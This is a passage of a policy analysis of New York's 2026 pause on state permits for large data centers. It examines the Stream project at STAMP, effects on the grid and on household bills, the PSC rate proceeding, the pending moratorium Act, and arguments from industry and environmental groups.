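Stream needs an air permit from DEC. In April, DEC told the company's consultants that their application needed an analysis of the state's climate law and a report on existing pollution in nearby disadvantaged communities. Stream sent more material within days. The order would exempt the application only if DEC had declared it complete before July 14, and there is no public record that it had. On July 13, more than 30 state legislators asked DEC to withhold any permits for the project until it met environmental and cultural review requirements, King reported. WAMC reported the next day that the order would likely affect the project and that GCEDC's lawyers were studying it.

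The project could also need a wetlands permit if DEC's finding stands. Stream's stormwater plan is less likely to be an obstacle, because the company intends to use a general permit, which remains available during the pause.

The order did not stop the town and county from considering their own approvals, as Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* explains. On November 11 the Nation said the project had not yet received any votes of approval. It credited its own campaign for the delay and asked Hochul to stop the data center permanently.

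Stream is still pursuing the project. The day after the order, Plug Power's chief executive said the company would go ahead with a $142 million sale of its land at STAMP to Stream, with a final closing deadline in March (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). Stream may therefore have to pay for the land months before the statewide study is done and the new rules are known.

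DEC might have been able to refuse the air permit without the order. New York's Environmental Justice Siting Law forbids DEC to issue a permit if the project would add more than a minimal amount of pollution to a disadvantaged community that already bears a disproportionate share. The state counts the Nation's territory as a disadvantaged community. The Nation argues that the law rules out the data center, while Stream's assessment found no disproportionate burden. The pause postpones DEC's decision on this dispute.

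### Which of Hochul's reasons fit

Of Hochul's reasons, the STAMP proposal best supports her warning about the grid. One customer would use more power than the state had to spare in 2026, and Stream has not shown that it would add any new supply. She is also right that bills would rise, but the likely increase from this project alone is small, and some households might be better off overall.

The project does not support Hochul's claim that data centers drain local water supplies, as long as Stream builds the dry cooling system that its figures imply. The project also uses a modest amount of land. Its location beside wetlands and the Big Woods is a stronger objection. The Nation's claim to that land is a matter of treaty rights, which Hochul did not include among her reasons. Her concern about noise is reasonable, but Stream's noise model is too incomplete to confirm it or rule it out.

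"Uncertainty" describes the project well. Stream doubled its size after a lawsuit, and GCEDC and DEC disagreed about whether a 14-year-old study was good enough. Much of this uncertainty came from the public agencies reviewing the project, and it would have remained even if the developer had kept to a fixed plan.

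## Whether a permit pause answers the concerns

Hochul's order probably paused a state air permit at STAMP, but it did not change what Stream would pay for electricity or stop local officials from voting on the project. The same mismatch exists across the state, because DEC's permits cover air, water and wetlands, while Hochul's best-supported reason concerns the electricity supply.

### What the pause does on its own

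No DEC permit limits how much electricity a data center may use. Most 300 MW sites probably have enough diesel generators to need an air permit for the exhaust, so the pause affects them only indirectly. A developer who used batteries for backup, chose dry cooling and built on old industrial land might need none of the paused permits, however much power the site drew.

Developers can still ask NYISO for grid studies and negotiate connection agreements during the pause. Existing data centers can keep running, and the pause doesn't change anyone's electricity rate.

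The pause holds back little demand. NYISO expects large loads to add roughly 200 MW of demand a year. Blocking a full year of that growth would reduce the 1,850 MW shortage forecast for 2036 by about a ninth, and that reduction would disappear if developers later caught up. The pause is therefore useful mainly because it gives agencies time to write rules.

| Hochul's concern | Effect of the pause alone | Measure meant to address it | Status in early December 2026 |
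|---|---|---|---|
| Grid capacity | Delays some new demand | PSC large-load proceeding | Staff proposals due February 12, 2027 |
| Household bills | No change in rates | Own power or a premium, Grid Acceleration Fund | Still proposals |
| Water | Holds up some new withdrawal permits | DEC review of its withdrawal rules | Report due July 14, 2027 |
| Air pollution and carbon | Holds up some new air permits | Statewide environmental study (GEIS) | Draft scope |
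| Land and noise | Little, since towns decide most of this | GEIS and local zoning | Draft scope |
| Towns' bargaining power | Gives some towns more time | Community Investment Framework | In use since September, voluntary |
| Tax breaks | None | Repeal of sales tax exemptions | Needs the Legislature, which returns in January 2027 |

### The rules that could change bills

The New York Public Service Commission's large-load proceeding, Case 26-E-0045, is the most important measure for bills, and it began five months before the pause. The commission's *Interconnection Reforms for Large Loads* (2026) lists two aims, to protect other ratepayers from added costs and to give large customers "timely, predictable, and cost-effective" connections. The second aim could bring more data centers to New York.

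By early December, the proceeding had produced a draft plan for the environmental study (September 17) and a technical conference (October 28), but DPS staff still had to write the white paper with their proposals. The PSC would normally take comments on those proposals before deciding anything, so new rates for data centers are unlikely before spring 2027.

Hochul's demand that data centers bring their own power or pay a premium was still a proposal. She repeated it in a newspaper op-ed on December 4, according to *Seneca Lake Guardian pushes back on Hochul’s plans for large data centers* (2026). How well it would protect households depends on the size of the premium.

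The Texas model gives a very rough idea of how large it would have to be. In that model, a comparable amount of new demand raised households' rates by 0.67 cents per kWh through wholesale prices. New York's households use about 51 TWh a year, so the same increase would cost them about $340 million. The 2,880 MW of large loads that NYISO expects by 2040 would use up to 25.2 TWh a year:

$340 million ÷ 25.2 TWh = about 1.3 cents per kWh

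A premium of 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour would repay households. If every other customer's rate also rose by 0.67 cents, the premium would have to be about 4 cents to repay them all. A 500 MW data center would pay about $59 million a year at the lower premium and about $175 million at the higher one. The state would also have to return the money through customers' bills. If it spent the money on something else, customers would still pay the higher wholesale prices.

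A data center with its own power plant would do more to hold down prices, because it would add supply. But if it relied on the grid for backup, the utility would still need lines large enough to serve it, and the state would need spare plants in case its own plant failed on a hot day. The power might also be dirty. Earthjustice's *AI Data Centers Must Bring Their Own NEW, RENEWABLE Energy* (2026) cites a forecast that gas will supply about 80 percent of the energy from such projects over the next five years, from a report the group wrote with the Better Data Center Project. Earthjustice wants Hochul to require enough new renewable energy to match a data center's full demand from the day it opens.

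The pause could hold up the DEC air permit that a large gas plant beside a data center would need. In the short run, Hochul may therefore be delaying some developers who are trying to do what she asks.

The Grid Acceleration Fund is even less certain, because the order only requires DPS to consider it. Irene Weiser, a Tompkins County legislator and coordinator of Fossil Free Tompkins, objects that the order says data centers "may" have to pay for grid upgrades in advance, when it should say "must." In *Control data center buildout before it controls us*, she makes the same complaint about protection against projects that fall through. Her reading is right, though the PSC could still make the payments mandatory.

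How well the fund protected customers would depend on its design. If the developer in the earlier worked example had paid for the upgrades up front, other customers' network rate would not have risen when the data center never opened. An insurance pool would protect customers only up to the amount in it, which might not be enough if the AI business slowed and several developers pulled out at once.

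Neither the fund nor the working group on connections appears to have published recommendations by early December. In her op-ed, Hochul again called for developers to pay for grid upgrades and also for energy-saving home improvements.

### Tax breaks and cheap hydropower

Hochul has promised legislation in the next session to end sales tax breaks for data centers. Accounts differ on whether she means all data centers or only very large ones. The repeal would not directly lower electric bills, but it could save the state a lot of money. About $730 million of the exemptions Stream sought for its STAMP project would presumably come from state taxes.

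Smaller data centers have received large subsidies too. State and local agencies have given at least $321 million to companies building 11 data centers in Rockland County since 2013, or about $1.08 million for each of the 298 full-time-equivalent jobs, according to a report by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany. Khalifeh (2026), in *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says*, writes that the sites paid $12.88 per MWh for power from the New York Power Authority, while the average household paid $244. The household price almost certainly includes delivery and the data centers' price probably does not, so the real gap is smaller than it looks.

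In December Hochul proposed to bar hyperscale data centers from this discounted hydropower. That could help other customers more directly than the tax repeal, because the Power Authority could sell them the power instead. She also wants to limit the tax breaks that industrial development agencies can offer. This would close a gap in her July plan, which dealt only with the sales tax.

### A study with no deadline

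In early December, DPS was still deciding what the GEIS would study and had not begun the analysis. The public could comment on the draft scope until November 4, almost four months after Hochul signed the order. DPS must still finish the scope, write a draft study, take comments, hold a hearing, and publish the final study and its findings. It could do all that by July 14, 2027, but with little time to spare.

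If DPS finishes late, the pause will continue past the year Hochul announced. Phillips Lytle warned developers on the first day that the order's lack of a deadline would cause uncertainty. Hochul could fix this by adding an end date to her order.

A firm deadline would also have the drawback of leaving less time for public input. State Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for more time to comment on the scope and for hearings around the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). More hearings would give residents a better chance to be heard but would make it harder to finish by July. Without an end date, though, developers bear the whole cost of any delay.

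### Payments to host towns

ESD published the Community Investment Framework on September 15, three days late, and kept $1 million per megawatt as a recommended minimum (Ward, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*, Reuters, 2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ says the amounts in the July outline are far higher than those in typical host community agreements (*New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*, 2026).

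For STAMP, the recommended minimum would be $500 million, or 2.6 percent of the project's $19.4 billion cost. With that figure, a town board that had never negotiated with a large company would know not to accept $5 million, but a developer could still reject the recommendation.

Weiser thinks the offer "sounds more like a bribe than good public policy," because the governor is encouraging towns to negotiate payments before anyone has finished studying the harm. She is especially worried about poor communities that badly need the money. *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, accepts the idea of payments but calls for the money to go to improvements for the whole community rather than "goodies" for individual residents.

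Hochul's December proposal goes much further than the framework. It would require a developer to hold a public hearing and sign a legally binding community benefits agreement before getting state environmental permits. If the town also had to sign, it could stop a project by refusing. That would give legal force to her promise that data centers will go only where communities want them, which the July order did not do.

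The proposal would help towns less if a county development agency could sign for them. At STAMP, the agency that promotes the project might then approve the benefits agreement over the neighbors' objections. The proposal also wouldn't resolve Weiser's complaint about timing, because a town would have to commit before DEC decided whether to grant the permits.

### Why 50 megawatts?

Other regulators and lawmakers also use 50 MW as a threshold. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered grid operators to justify how they connect customers above 50 MW to high-voltage lines (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). New Jersey lawmakers used 50 MW in a bill on data centers' electricity rates (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). Sharing a threshold makes it easier to fit state rules to federal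 ones, but it does not show that a 45 MW site is harmless.

The Act would set its moratorium's threshold at 20 MW, which would probably cover few additional projects in NYISO's queue. In June, Senator Gonzalez counted 28 large data centers in the queue requesting a total of 9,682 MW, an average of about 346 MW each (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

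The queue could be missing many proposals between 20 and 50 MW, though, because sites of that size don't have to join it if they connect to a utility's local lines. Ten 45 MW sites would together use more power than the state had to spare in the summer of 2026, and the order would not pause any of them.

Hochul's threshold also gives developers a reason to plan 49 MW data centers. The rule about adjoining land stops them from splitting up one campus, but they could still build several smaller sites in different towns.

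A 50 MW threshold makes more sense for addressing strain on the grid than for addressing local harms such as water use and noise. A 20 MW data center that cools by evaporation all year would use about 228,000 gallons of water a day, which is a significant amount for a small town that relies on wells. Noise depends more on the fans and the distance to the nearest house than on whether the site uses 40 or 60 MW.

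If DataBank's figure of 15 MW is right, its expansion in Orangetown is too small to be covered by Hochul's pause or, on its own, by the Act's. The Act's pause could still apply if regulators also counted the existing site. The environmental impact statement that Orangetown's planning board has required may give neighbors more useful information than either pause would.

### What the Act would add

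The Act would make many of the order's suggestions legally binding. Its moratorium, much like Hochul's, would cover DEC permits for one year, but most of its other provisions would continue after that.

| | Hochul's order | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length of the pause | Until DPS finishes the GEIS | One year |
| Project already under construction | No exemption | Exempt if work began by the Act's effective date |
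| Agency in charge of the study | DPS | DEC |
| Electricity rates | DPS considers ways to protect customers | Separate rate class from 20 MW |
| Water rates | No change | Separate rate class from 20 MW |
| Renewable power | DPS considers it | At least a third of electricity by 2030 |
| Hearings | On the statewide study | In the host community, before permits |
| Community payments | Voluntary | Mandatory from 20 MW |
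| Construction labor | Guidance for towns | Prevailing wages and other standards from 5 MW |

A separate rate class would let the PSC calculate what data centers cost to serve and compare it with what they pay. The Act would not set the rates itself, so the PSC could still set them too low.

According to DLA Piper, the Act defines any site with a peak demand of 1 MW or more as a data center, and some of its renewable energy and labor rules start at 5 MW. It would therefore affect many data centers that have nothing to do with AI. Burns (2026) reported in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact* that existing sites could also face new costs, especially those whose cooling uses a lot of water.

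A data center could meet the renewable requirement by buying a third of its power from existing solar or wind farms, without causing anyone to build a new one. Earthjustice's demand for new renewable supply is stricter in this respect.

The Act would be more lenient toward developers than the order in one way. It would exempt projects that had started construction, along with renewals and modifications of existing approvals, according to TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. But Hochul's order could still hold up an exempt project if it needed a DEC permit.

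Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the Act by December 4, and had until the end of the year to decide. It was one of more than 750 bills the Legislature passed in 2026, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). Dalban reported that the bill had not yet reached the governor on December 2, when Gonzalez and other supporters held a rally. Two days later, Earthjustice praised Hochul for "indicating she will sign" it. Earthjustice has campaigned for the bill, and its statement suggests she will sign but does not prove it.

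Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that the Legislature amends it in January. New York governors often make such deals, known as chapter amendments. The amended law could use her 50 MW threshold or drop the rules for smaller sites. Her staff said in July that they were still working with lawmakers on the issue, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), so such a compromise would not be surprising.

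If Hochul signs the Act in December and its moratorium takes effect immediately, the one-year pause will last until December 2027, five months past the end date her press release gave for the order's pause. The state could also end up with two overlapping studies, one by DPS and one by DEC, unless lawmakers combine them.

### Will investors and jobs go elsewhere?

Industry groups and construction unions fear that developers will leave New York and not return. City Journal's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake* calls the order a message to investors to "build somewhere else," and argues that the length of the pause matters less than Hochul's willingness to impose one. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC warned in June that a blanket moratorium would slow investment in infrastructure and urged Hochul to veto the Act, according to a news story reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026).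 By October, Samuels was more comfortable with Hochul's narrower order.

Hochul responds that companies will value clear rules. "They'll come back to New York on our terms," she said in July (King, 2026). She may be right about the long run, since a developer planning a $19 billion project would want to know what it will have to pay for the grid. But until the pause has an end date and the PSC has set the rates, companies have less certainty than they had before.

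The industry has probably lost less so far than its warnings suggest. Only one of the 51 large loads in NYISO's queue was under construction in May, and developers often abandon projects for reasons other than a permit pause. Stream is still buying land at STAMP and TeraWulf is still redesigning its Lansing project, although other developers may have decided not to apply at all.

Construction workers face a more immediate loss. Marc Herbst of the Long Island Contractors' Association said the pause meant "real work disappears" for the crews who build the sites and the roads and power lines that serve them, King reported. The pipe trades union, whose members install the cooling pipes, called the order a job killer. Those workers can't make up a year's lost wages when a project starts later.

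A delay doesn't eliminate jobs if the project still goes ahead, and the new rules could make those jobs better. The Act would require prevailing wages, apprenticeships and American-made iron or steel. In December Hochul proposed making local tax incentives for new construction depend on project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions with unions before work begins. Those terms would help union members most if developers still want to build.

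CenterState CEO, a business group in central New York, wants the state to regulate data centers without a moratorium. The group's *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers* cites the state's Green Chips program, which requires chip makers to meet environmental and community standards in return for support. The program is a good model for projects that want subsidies. A developer that wanted none would have less reason to agree to such standards, unless the state made them a condition of permits or electricity service.

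### Is the order too weak?

Environmental groups disagree about the order. The New York League of Conservation Voters supports it. *Statement from NYLCV President Julie Tighe on Governor’s Hochul’s Moratorium* calls it "a thoughtful step" that gives the state time to protect the grid and the environment. Seneca Lake Guardian, a Finger Lakes group, wants to keep large data centers out altogether. *Seneca Lake Guardian pushes back on Hochul’s plans for large data centers* reports that co-founder Yvonne Taylor dismissed Hochul's December plan, saying that larger payments from developers would not make such sites good neighbors.

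Hochul intends to let data centers proceed once they meet the state's standards, so no set of standards would satisfy Taylor's group. Other critics object to how the state is writing those standards, and they have a stronger case.

The order requires the generic environmental impact statement to assess the construction and operation of data centers. But the environmental group NRDC says in *Protect New York from Data Center Threats* that the draft scope leaves out both. Weiser acknowledges that the plan lists water, air and noise, but says it doesn't specify what data the Department of Public Service will collect, how the department will analyze them or what would count as significant harm.

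The usefulness of the GEIS could depend on how specific its findings are. A town needs to know how much water a 50 MW site can safely take from an aquifer like Batavia's, which requires measurements and a clear limit. A finding that evaporative cooling "may affect local water supplies" would add nothing to what the town already knows.

Earthjustice also objects that the draft scope includes no outcome in which developers build no data centers. State law requires an environmental impact statement to consider taking no action. But if DPS defines its action as changing the connection rules, "no action" means keeping the old rules, under which developers could still build. A real comparison would project New York's power prices, emissions and water use with no new data centers, with the 1,700 MW that NYISO expects, and with several times that amount.

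DPS had not published the final scope by early December, so it could still give DEC and the Department of Health the defined roles that Earthjustice and 23 other groups requested without starting over. New York City raised similar concerns in its comments, so they are not limited to groups that oppose data centers.

### Could rate rules alone have protected bills?

New Jersey tried to protect ratepayers without a statewide pause. In July, a week before Hochul signed her order, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three bills, including one that creates a separate process for setting data centers' rates, according to readMedia. That bill covers existing data centers as well as new ones, so New Jersey did not need to stop construction while officials worked out what to charge.

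New York could have done the same. The PSC already had authority over utility rates, and its large-load proceeding would have continued without the order. For most of the delivery charge, good rate rules would do everything a pause could do and more. They could make data centers pay for the upgrades they need, require minimum bills and collect deposits against stranded assets. They would also stay in effect after construction resumed.

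Critics of the order told King that other states had shown a moratorium was unnecessary. Some cited a pledge that Trump obtained from leading technology companies to cover energy and other costs for data centers. A pledge is much weaker than a rate rule. This one may not bind developers such as Stream, which build for technology companies, and covering a data center's own costs would not repay other customers for higher wholesale prices.

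Rate rules also have trouble addressing wholesale prices, though less in New York than in New Jersey. Data centers in Virginia raise the capacity prices that New Jersey households pay, and New Jersey regulators can't charge those data centers for it. NYISO's market covers only New York, so a premium on the state's data centers would apply to most of the data center demand that raises prices there. A premium wouldn't add supply, so New York would still need new power plants or customers with flexible demand to prevent a shortage.

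The best argument for adding a pause is that some costs are hard to recover later. Suppose a utility builds a $200 million substation for a data center under the old rules. The PSC can raise the data center's rates the following year, but if its owner has gone bankrupt or left New York, other customers will have to pay for the substation. A pause reduces that risk while the PSC decides how much to collect from data centers in advance.

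The PSC could have reduced the same risk more directly by requiring temporary deposits from every new large customer. A 500 MW factory, which Hochul's order exempts, would leave the same unpaid bill as a 500 MW data center if it closed early.
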